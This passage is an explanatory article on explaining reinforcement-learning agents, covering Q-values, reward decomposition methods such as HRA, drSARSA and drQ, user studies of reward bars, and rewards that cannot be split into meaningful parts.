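# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents whose reward cannot be split into readable parts

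## Rewards, values and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and training changes the agent to raise its expected total score. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots and self-driving cars, and more recently for language models. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can look at its internal numbers and see why it chose one action over another.

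Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons. One established method splits the reward into named parts and shows which parts favoured the action the agent took. But many rewards have no such parts. What can people still find out about an agent trained on one of them? One small example is enough to introduce the terms needed to answer that.

### States, actions, rewards and values

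A robot at a fork has to reach a door. A short route leads up past a flight of stairs, and a longer one leads down around a wall. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar robot; the numbers here are illustrative.

The state is the robot's situation at one moment, in this case the square it stands on. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. After each action the robot enters a new state and receives a reward: 10 for arriving at the door, −4 for stepping onto the square beside the stairs, and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run from the fork to the door. The upper route takes three moves, the first onto the square beside the stairs, and the lower route takes five.

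The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two routes come out as

$$\text{up: } -4 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 4.1 \qquad \text{down: } 0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$$

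A policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return (the average over any randomness) from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the robot heads straight for the door after its first move, the Q-values at the fork are the two returns above. The simplest policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot goes down. Many agents have a separate policy network and use estimates of future reward only to grade actions during training, but the estimate is still a single sum.

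### Where the reasons go

Nobody tells the agent its Q-values in advance; it has to learn them. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent corrects its estimate after every move. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot's estimate for "up" starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the robot has already learned that the square beside the stairs is worth 9, because the door is two moves away. It goes up and receives −4. The rule adds $0.9 \times 9$ to that, gets 4.1, and moves the estimate halfway there, to 2.05. The next attempt brings it to about 3.08, and later attempts bring it closer to 4.1. Each update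 adds the penalty for the stairs to the value expected from the door, and the algorithm keeps only the combined number.

The robot needs only the sum to choose its actions, but the sum is close to useless for explaining them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe such a policy as "devoid of any information" for an explanation beyond the fact that some actions have lower expected utility than others. A user who asks why the robot did not go up can get the correct answer that down had a higher expected return, but can do nothing with it.

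The user also cannot infer the reason for a Q-value from the number alone. If the stairs carried no penalty, but the door at the end of the upper route were locked about half the time and a locked door ended the episode, "up" would be worth about half of 8.1, which is again roughly 4.1. The robot would have the same Q-values as before and make the same choice, but the remedy would be to unlock the door instead of fencing off the stairs.

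A Q-value also loses information about when rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone choosing between a path to a treasure chest worth 4 points and a path with four coins worth 1 point each. At a discount factor of 0.95, the chest path has a Q-value of 3.26 and the coin path 3.52. Without discounting, both would be worth 4, so the whole difference comes from how soon the points arrive. But the two Q-values don't show that one path gives a single large reward late and the other gives several small rewards earlier. The discounted expected rewards at each step always add up to the Q-value, but they can't be recovered from it.

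Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this point in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an agent that picks one of two branches and then one of two endings. On either branch, the better ending gives a reward of 2 and the worse gives 1, and there are no other rewards. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, so an observer who sees that value at the start cannot tell which branch the agent expects to follow. The proof rules out a general method for recovering an agent's expected future from its Q-values after training. Some agents' expected futures may still be recoverable, because the proof depends on a tie between two equally good routes. Yau and colleagues conclude that the information has to be collected while the agent learns.

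### Dense, sparse and terminal rewards

How much there is to recover depends on how often the reward is nonzero. A dense reward is nonzero at most steps, such as a point for every metre the robot moves closer to the door. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, like the robot's reward above. A terminal reward is a sparse reward that comes only at the end of the episode, such as the reward for a win or loss in chess.

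A programmer can write the reward as code, as with the 10 points and the −4 points here. When nobody can express the task as a formula, developers collect human judgements of the agent's behaviour and train a network on them to compute the reward.

### What people ask of an agent

People who watch the robot mostly want to know why it went down, why it did not go up, and what it will do next. Alabdulkarim and colleagues observe that people often ask for explanations in the "why not" form, and that they ask when an agent surprises them, even if it is doing nothing wrong. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) adds broader questions about what the agent is working towards overall, what it is trying to get done in its next few moves, and what would have to be different for it to act otherwise.

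These questions are harder to answer than the usual one about an image classifier, which is what in the picture led to the label. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods from image classification can show which input features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. For example, a heat map over the robot's camera image might mark the stairs as important, but the user would still not know whether the robot avoids them because of a penalty or because it often falls there.

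A local explanation covers one decision in one state, such as "the robot went down here because of the stairs." A global explanation describes the whole policy or a large part of it. For the example robot, this could be "in corridors laid out like this one, the robot will take a detour of up to six extra moves to stay away from the stairs." Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions, although users usually see sequences.

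### Faithful and plausible explanations

A language generator attached to the robot might produce the sentence "I took the lower corridor because it is better lit". Most people would accept this explanation of the choice, but it is false if the robot has no light sensor.

For language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. They want researchers to define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility, and to treat it as a matter of degree, since a single counterexample is enough to "disprove" almost any method. Faithfulness is also different from being right about the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu which says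 that a good argument for the correct answer may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. A faithful explanation of why the robot went down therefore gives the actual reason, even if it was a bad one.

The risk is practical in reinforcement learning because some systems learn to explain by imitating people. Researchers collect human explanations of an agent's actions and train a generator to produce similar ones. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such rationalisations may increase people's trust in the agent without being based on how it makes decisions.

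Researchers commonly use two tests to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. In one, people study the explanations and then predict the agent's next action in a new state. In the other, people say whether they found an explanation clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers prefer the first because the second measures people's opinions. Alabdulkarim and colleagues used both tests on explanations such as "going up leads past the stairs". Participants who saw these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than those who saw other standard explanations, and also rated them as more understandable and useful. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within the field, only 55 included a user study of any sort.

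Next-action prediction is easy to set up, but Gyevnar and Towers list three weaknesses. The action may be easy to guess without any explanation. In a task of a thousand moves, one correct guess is little evidence that someone understands the larger plan. The test also excludes explanations that mention what the agent will do next, which is often what a user wants to know. As an alternative, they propose training several agents on different reward functions and asking people to pick each agent's goal from a list. This assumes that an agent's goal is whatever it was rewarded for, which may not be true. If a robot was trained to reach a door that always stood at the end of a blue carpet, it may have learned to follow blue carpet. An accurate account of what an agent was rewarded for can therefore be wrong about what the trained agent pursues.

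People can also predict well from a false explanation. For example, "it prefers the better-lit corridor" may give correct predictions until someone moves the lamp. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, therefore has the observer predict the model's output on a slightly altered question, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction.

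The other common test checks the explanation against the agent itself, without involving people. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable when a concrete query to the model can settle whether it is true. For example, "With the stairs fenced off, the robot would go up" can be checked by changing the state and running the policy. An importance score estimated by a separate calculation is weaker evidence, because running the agent does not directly settle whether the score is right. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robot controllers that write out their reasoning before they move. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the written reasoning causes the action, and verifying it means intervening on the reasoning. Behavioural faithfulness can be judged from recorded traces alone, which is easier but gives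 weaker evidence.

Doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on another. In the image-model experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), some training methods improved the plausibility of explanations more reliably than their faithfulness. Another made the models less dependent on a misleading shortcut in the images, but its explanations scored worse on faithfulness. These models are classifiers, not agents, so the results are only a warning for reinforcement learning. Different tests of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary across tasks and models.

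### Explaining by reward needs parts

The robot with the stairs penalty can give a good answer to "why not up?" if it keeps one Q-value for the door and another for the stairs. The user can then see that the stairs decided the choice. This approach is called reward decomposition. Saulières found ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects, and eight of them rely on decomposition.

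In a version with a terminal reward, the robot gets 10 for reaching the door and nothing for anything else, but on the square beside the stairs it falls one time in four, and a fall ends the episode. "Up" is worth $0.75 \times 8.1$, or about 6.08, against 6.56 for "down". The robot still chooses "down", and the stairs are still the reason. But the reward function no longer has an entry for the stairs, only one for the door, so splitting it by source returns the same two Q-values that the user started with. A network trained on human judgements to score behaviour poses a similar difficulty, since it typically outputs one score with no labelled entries to separate.

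## How splitting a reward explains an agent's choices

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) developed reward decomposition as a way to explain agents. It gives the example of the video game Dota 2, where OpenAI trained agents on a reward that adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total. If the environment also provides each quantity separately, the agent can learn how much of each to expect from an action, and a user can compare two actions on each quantity.

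### One Q-value for each component

Write $C$ for the set of reward components and $R_c$ for the reward of component $c$, so that $R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$. The component Q-value $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is a Q-value under the policy $\pi$ that counts only rewards of type $c$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the total splits in the same way as the reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{c} R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{c} Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

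The equation is exact, and it holds for any policy as long as every component Q-value refers to the same one. For the robot at the fork, the two components are the door and the stairs:

| Action | Door | Stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, with the stairs penalty | 8.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Up, with no penalty but a door that is locked half the time | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Down | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |

The two versions of "up" have nearly equal totals but different components. With the penalty, "up" would be better by 1.54 on the door component alone, but the stairs component reverses the choice. With the unreliable door, the stairs component contributes nothing, and the door component makes "down" the better choice.

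### Which next action the update assumes

The robot still has to learn these numbers. The methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare all apply the Q-learning rule to each component separately, moving $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward just received for component $c$. They differ only in $a'$, the action the update assumes the agent will take next.

| Method | Assumed next action $a'$ | What $Q_c$ comes to estimate |
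|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component $c$ alone | The most that any policy could collect of $c$ |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes next during training, including random ones | What the exploring agent collects of $c$ |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all components | What the best overall policy collects of $c$ |

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced hybrid reward architecture (HRA) to speed up learning, not to explain an agent's choices. A single reward component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so a network can learn its value more easily than the value of the whole reward. The HRA agent reached above-human scores in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

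For explanation, HRA has a serious flaw. Each component Q-value assumes that the agent will devote the rest of the episode to that one component, and the agent then adds up these incompatible plans. The sum is at least as large as the value of the best real policy, and often larger:

$$\sum_c \max_\pi Q_c^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues show the result in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15. Reaching the treasure ends the episode. Their HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, one move from collecting it, but moved right into a wall and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out.

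The component Q-values explain this behaviour. HRA predicted roughly the same treasure reward as the other methods, but it added a gold reward to every move that didn't end the episode. To see how that leads to the wall, suppose the gold is five moves away, the agent can't get back from it to the treasure, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Move | Treasure | Gold | HRA's total |
|---|---|---|---|
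| Up, to the treasure | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9.51 | 24.36 |
| One step towards the gold | 14.70 | 9.61 | 24.31 |

The treasure value for bumping into the wall is based on the agent going up next, while the gold value is based on it heading for the gold. A step towards the gold would add 0.10 to the gold value but take 0.15 off the treasure value, so the agent stays put. The numbers are the same on the next move, so it stays put again. It collects neither reward, and its actual return from that cell is 0.

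These values are a faithful explanation in one sense, because the agent chooses the action with the highest total and the gold estimate determined which action that was. But someone who reads "it went right because of the gold" will expect the agent to fetch the gold, which it never does.

Cliffworld is small enough that Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate exactly how much of each reward component the agent's current policy would collect. They compared these correct values with the learned ones at each stage of training. HRA's values stayed far off, while the average error of neural-network versions of drSARSA and drQ fell to nearly zero. Unlike HRA, those two also learned the best policy.

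drSARSA has a less obvious problem. It builds on an algorithm that Russell and Zimdars published in 2003 for rewards split among several agents, and it learns the values of the policy the agent follows during training. That policy is usually ε-greedy: the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A robot that sometimes stumbles towards the stairs at random will therefore learn a small stairs penalty even for the lower route. After training, developers usually switch the random moves off, but the penalty remains in the explanation. Reducing ε during training is no cure, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent only learns those by trying them.

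drQ, short for decomposed reward Q-learning, avoids both problems. It first finds the action with the highest total in the new state and then uses that same action to update every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover the components, since the assumed next action keeps changing while the totals are still wrong. Their proof shows that the updates become well behaved after a finite number of steps.

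The theorem applies to agents that store a separate number for every state and action. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's rule with that of RD², a later neural method that also chooses the next action using the summed Q-values.

### Comparing two actions

With the components in hand, a user can ask why the agent preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$. The reward difference explanation is the list of differences between their component Q-values:

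$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative one a reason against it. The differences add up to the agent's overall preference, and an interface can draw them as a bar chart with one bar per component. In an Atari example from *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent chose to move left rather than move left and fire. The difference was +0.396 for the gopher component and −0.047 for the ground component, so the gopher component accounts for the choice.

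Two bars are easy to read, but a reward like the one for Dota 2 would produce more than ten. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list. Take a delivery drone that prefers flying over a town to flying around it, with these made-up differences: +6 for delivery time, +3 for battery use, +1 for wind, −5 for noise and −2 for collision risk. The disadvantage $d$ of flying over the town is the total size of the negative differences:

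$$d = 5 + 2 = 7$$

The positive half of the explanation is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds $d$. Delivery time alone gives 6, which is too little, but adding battery use gives 9, which is enough, so the set doesn't include wind. A program can find this set by adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until the total exceeds $d$.

The negative half shows why every item in the positive half is necessary. Remove the smallest item, battery use, and the remaining advantage is

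$$v = 9 - 3 = 6$$

The next step is to find the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds $v$. Noise alone gives 5, which is too little, but noise and collision risk together give 7, so both belong in the explanation. If they outweigh the positive set with its smallest item removed, they also outweigh it with any other item removed instead. The user would read that the drone flies over the town because the savings in time and battery outweigh the noise and the collision risk.

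This shortens the explanation only from five reasons to four, and it doesn't shorten it at all when every reason is needed. When every difference is positive, both halves of the explanation are empty, because $a_1$ is better in every respect. An earlier version, from planning research in 2009, left out the negative reasons and assumed the worst possible value for anything it did not mention. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that this produces longer explanations. They prefer to use the agent's predicted values, because its preference is based on them.

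They tried the formats on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently. Its reward is already split into a crash penalty, a landing bonus, fuel costs and shaping rewards, small extra rewards that a programmer adds to guide learning. The drQ agent landed safely. But in a state near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, its minimal sufficient explanation contained the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad. The real objective had hardly any influence on its choices, which an engineer could not have known from seeing only safe landings.

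The HRA agent left its engines off and crashed. The bars showed that it left them off because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. HRA also predicted large positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. Other components could easily have hidden the error in the total value.

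### Do the explanations help people?

Juozapaitis and colleagues read these charts themselves, as experts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested similar charts on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four quadrants, and its reward had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw bars for the component Q-values, saliency maps (which mark the parts of the input that most affect the network's output), or both.

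At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing the move and its explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw reward bars did better than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the effect of the saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). The group with only reward bars did not score significantly higher than the group with neither.

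Prediction accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over time. At one point the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone in the bars-only group guessed wrong. The agent's own health was important there, but the bars didn't show which inputs mattered. At three other points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants ran out of time trying to take everything into account. The group with both explanations had 17 time-outs, while the other three groups had 10 in total. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also cites earlier work in which people found numerical rewards and costs overwhelming when the policy was complex.

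The agent in this study learned with decomposed SARSA, and its reward bars revealed the problem with exploration. The bars showed heavy predicted penalties for damage to friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. Once trained, the agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit when it had an alternative, but it had done so at random while exploring. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed this "paranoia". They had found a real error in the agent's estimates, which is useful to a developer but would have misled a user who took the bars as a forecast.

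Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out what several agents prioritised. After screening, 127 people took part in a study with a simulated highway and 159 in one with Pacman. The highway agents had different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the rightmost lane. For each pair of reward components, participants said which the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. Two of the four conditions included reward bars. The conditions also differed in how the researchers chose the example states, using either HIGHLIGHTS, a policy summary that selects states where the choice of action matters most, or random sampling, which favours common states.

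Reward bars improved the answers in both studies, however the researchers picked the states. In the highway study, the four comparisons of conditions with and without bars gave p-values between 0.014 and 0.018, and in the Pacman study all four were below 0.001. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and across all agents, combining it with reward bars was no better than using reward bars with sampled states.

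It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these were the success rates for that comparison:

| | Sampled states | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| With reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The confidence intervals for 44% and 55% overlap, so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain. Even the best group got the comparison right only about half the time.

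The test strongly favoured reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to say which component the agent preferred, and the bars display the size of each component. People with bars also saw still images, while people without them watched short videos, so the format differed along with the information. Ratings of satisfaction and confidence barely differed between conditions, and on the highway they did not differ at all, so a study that relied on those ratings would have missed the benefit.

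Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA. They describe the component values as a reflection of the agent's "true decision-making policy", but the Cliffworld results support only part of that claim. The values determine which action an HRA agent chooses, but they may not accurately predict the rewards it will go on to collect. The highway and Pacman studies tested whether people could read the agent's priorities, not whether the agent received the predicted rewards.

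The Pacman agents also show that nobody can tell an agent's priorities from its reward function alone. A normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5, and the ghosts between 20 and 160. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues had to watch each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games to decide what it preferred.

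### Agents with a separate policy network

HRA, drSARSA and drQ choose actions by comparing Q-values, which is practical only when there are few actions. A robot that can set each motor to any strength has infinitely many. For such tasks, developers often use actor-critic methods, in which a policy network (the actor) proposes actions and a second network (the critic) estimates their Q-values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends reward decomposition to these agents by giving the critic one output per reward component, updating each output with that component's reward, and adding the outputs together to train the actor.

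MacGlashan and colleagues applied this to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They treat that bonus as one more component. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. The plain version learned clearly worse than the original algorithm, partly because it took the lower estimate separately for each component. Suppose one critic predicts 5 and −3 for two components, a total of 2, and the other predicts 3 and −2, a total of 1. Taking the lower value for each component gives 3 and −3, a total of 0, which is lower than either critic's total. The researchers instead use all the components from the critic with the lower total.

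They also added a training technique that stops the updates for different components from conflicting. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic on average over eight simulated control tasks. Splitting the reward makes the learning problem harder, but it need not make the agent worse.

A reward difference explanation needs a second action for comparison, and with continuous actions there is no obvious one to choose. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence, which is how far the agent's action would shift in one improvement step if that component were missing:

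$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a\, w_i Q_i(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that component, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\nabla_a$ is the slope of the Q-value as the action changes. The second form follows because the two totals differ by $w_i Q_i$. A component can therefore have a large value but almost no influence, if the agent would collect about the same amount of that reward whichever action it took.

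In a simulation of a two-legged robot on rough ground, the reward for moving forward had the most influence for nearly the whole run. The penalty for falling had the most influence when the robot was about to topple into a pit and when it met an obstacle it could not pass. The robot stood still at the obstacle because it lost less reward by standing than by falling. Measurements of influence also showed that the falling penalty dominated early in training, when the robot hardly moved. MacGlashan and colleagues lowered the weight of that penalty to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made more progress early on.

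On Lunar Lander, they compared each component's prediction with what the agent then received. Near the end of the episode, the landing prediction went flat when it should have changed. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations stayed constant during the wait, so nothing in them indicated how close the reward was. Adding a timer to the observations improved the predictions. They also found that shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen.

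These are tools for developers, and MacGlashan and colleagues did not test them on users. They also warn that the values are the agent's own estimates and can be wrong. A developer cannot predict what a retrained agent would do by changing the weights on the chart, because the component values apply only to the current policy. In an actor-critic agent, the values explain choices less directly, because the critic's values shaped the actor during training but the actor picks the action. The link between values and choices is weaker still for methods that improve the policy directly from the returns it achieved, without learning Q-values.

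### Where the components come from

In all of these examples, people had written the components into the reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues only had to expose terms that the programs for their eight tasks already added up. Juozapaitis and colleagues slightly changed the Lunar Lander simulator to expose its reward terms and divided its shaping reward into four further terms.

A language model can now do some of this work. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the user asks questions about a trained agent in ordinary language, and a set of GPT-4.1 instances selects and runs the explanation tools. One instance rewrites the reward function's Python code to return several numbers instead of one, and gives each number a short name. If the new code fails to run, another instance suggests a correction.

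Their test case is a controller for four connected water tanks, which has to keep two of the water levels, $h_1$ and $h_2$, at their targets. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\big[\,100\,(h_1\text{ error})^2 + 100\,(h_2\text{ error})^2 + (\text{change in pump voltages})^2\,\big]$$

The reward code splits naturally into an $h_1$ term, an $h_2$ term and a control-effort term. To explain an action, the system runs the trained policy forward in a simulator and records each term over time. In one example, the controller first corrected the large error in $h_2$ and then reduced both errors together. This method requires a simulator but no retraining of the agent.

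Kim and colleagues report about 97% accuracy in matching questions to the right explanation tool. That figure doesn't measure how well the model splits rewards, which they illustrate only by example. A developer could at least check that the new terms add up to the original reward on recorded data, although this would not show that the terms are named correctly. The tank reward is also an easy case, because its terms already appear side by side in the code.

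### What the method assumes

The developer has to know the components before training, because the agent learns a separate value for each one. With a good simulator, someone can instead write the components down after training and run the trained policy to see how much of each it collects, as in the water-tank example.

The components also have to add up to the reward, with or without fixed weights. Each component can be any function of the state and the action, including the squared errors in the tank controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which also shows when the agent expects each component, keeps the requirement that they form a sum. If the reward multiplies its conditions together, or is given only when all of them hold, the component Q-values no longer add up to the total.

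During training, the agent must observe the value of every reward component at every step. Many of these values can be zero, as the door reward is until the robot arrives. But if the environment returns only the total, the update rules lack the $r_c$ values they need, even if the programmer knows that the total is a sum.

Finally, the components have to mean something to the person who reads them. A split into "term 1" and "term 2" could satisfy all the other conditions and let drQ learn the correct values, but the user would still not know why the robot avoided the stairs. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they have in mind and designing the split around their answers.

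## When a reward has no meaningful parts

A sparse reward can still have readable parts. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a small textbook grid in which the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal square, −1 for entering a fire, and 0 everywhere else. The agent slips to a random side 35% of the time, so it has about a 17.5% chance of falling into the fire when it walks past. A separate fire component would show that risk, even though the reward is 0 on almost every step. The reward for winning at chess is just as sparse but has no parts to separate.

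| | Has readable parts | Has no obvious readable parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +1 for the goal, −1 for the fire | 1 for winning at chess, 0 otherwise |
| Dense | Penalties at every step for two water-level errors and for pump effort | A neural network's score for every frame of a video |

A neural network that computes the reward might score one frame 0.62 and the next 0.65. It may add up recognisable quantities internally, but it outputs a single number. If it was trained on human judgements, many other scoring rules may fit those judgements equally well.

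*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) uses sparseness as a stand-in for interpretability, because people can check a reward function more easily when only a few states give a nonzero reward. By that measure, the chess reward is ideal. Anyone can understand "1 for a win", but it does not explain why the agent moved its bishop.

### Any reward can be split

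It would be natural to call a reward non-decomposable if nobody can write it as a sum. But no such reward exists, because for any function $g$ of the state and action,

$$R(s,a) = g(s,a) + \big(R(s,a) - g(s,a)\big)$$

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, observe that every environment has an "endless array" of ways to split its reward. One of their examples gives each of $n$ components an equal share of the reward. Another puts the whole reward in one component and zero in the rest. Both splits add up to the original reward but provide no new information.

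A reward is non-decomposable if it cannot be written as a sum of two or more components that each mean something to a person. Whether a reward fits this definition depends partly on who is reading. A component called "angular velocity" may be clear to an engineer but not to a passenger.

The freedom to choose $g$ creates a problem, because the same Q-value difference can be split in different ways. Suppose a self-driving car has one chance to overtake, and its Q-value for overtaking is 2 points higher than for staying in lane. The programmer's split gives overtaking +3 for progress and −1 for risk. Adding 5 points to the progress reward for overtaking and subtracting 5 from the risk reward changes the split to +8 and −6. Moving 4 points from progress to risk instead changes it to −1 and +3.

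| Split | Progress | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 points moved to progress | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| 4 points moved to risk | −1 | +3 | +2 |

A passenger who saw the second row would think the car had accepted a serious danger for a large gain. In the third row, the car overtook because overtaking was safer, and it lost a little progress. Yet the car's total reward and best policy are the same in all three cases.

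The car's behavior can't show which row is right. If the programmer wrote a crash penalty into the code, that is a good reason to prefer the first row. Without such a record, choosing between the rows requires another criterion. For instance, Grimm and Singh's learning algorithm searches for parts that the agent can collect separately.

### A reward for two conditions at once

With a fixed list of conditions, it is sometimes possible to prove that a reward doesn't split. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point if a parcel arrives on time ($A$) and intact ($B$), and 0 otherwise. Write 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that fails. If the reward were a sum of one part for punctuality and one for the parcel's state, $R(A,B) = f(A) + h(B)$, then

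$$R(1,1) + R(0,0) = f(1) + h(1) + f(0) + h(0) = R(1,0) + R(0,1)$$

But the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no such $f$ and $h$ exist. The trivial splits with $g$ still exist, but at least one part of each has to depend on both conditions.

Giving half a point for each condition would get around the proof, but it changes what the robot should do. Suppose the robot can take a rough road, which always gets the parcel there on time but broken, or fly, which delivers it on time and intact with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it.

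| Action | 1 point for both conditions | Half a point for each |
|---|---|---|
| Rough road | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flight | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the original reward the robot flies. Under the new one it takes the rough road and delivers a broken parcel every time.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If the two conditions together are still worth 1 point, one of them must be worth at least 0.5. An action that secures only that condition then scores higher than the flight. That action could be the rough road, or a slow road that delivers the parcel intact but late. The two rewards agree when some action reliably achieves both conditions, because both give that action the maximum of 1. They disagree when the robot has to gamble or compromise, which is also when people are most likely to want an explanation.

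Keeping the original reward and predicting each condition separately doesn't recover the average reward either. A policy that takes the rough road 40% of the time, takes the slow road 40% of the time, and otherwise loses the parcel has a 0.4 probability of delivering it on time and a 0.4 probability of delivering it intact. The flight has the same two probabilities, but it earns 0.4 on average while the mixed policy earns 0, so no formula can calculate the average reward from those two probabilities alone.

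### Equal credit and interaction terms

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, can split the reward without changing it. It adds the participants one at a time, records how much each raises the payoff, and averages these increases over all possible orders. For a parcel that arrives on time and intact, the condition added second always raises the reward from 0 to 1. Each condition comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half a point. If only one condition holds, the reward is 0 and that condition gets nothing.

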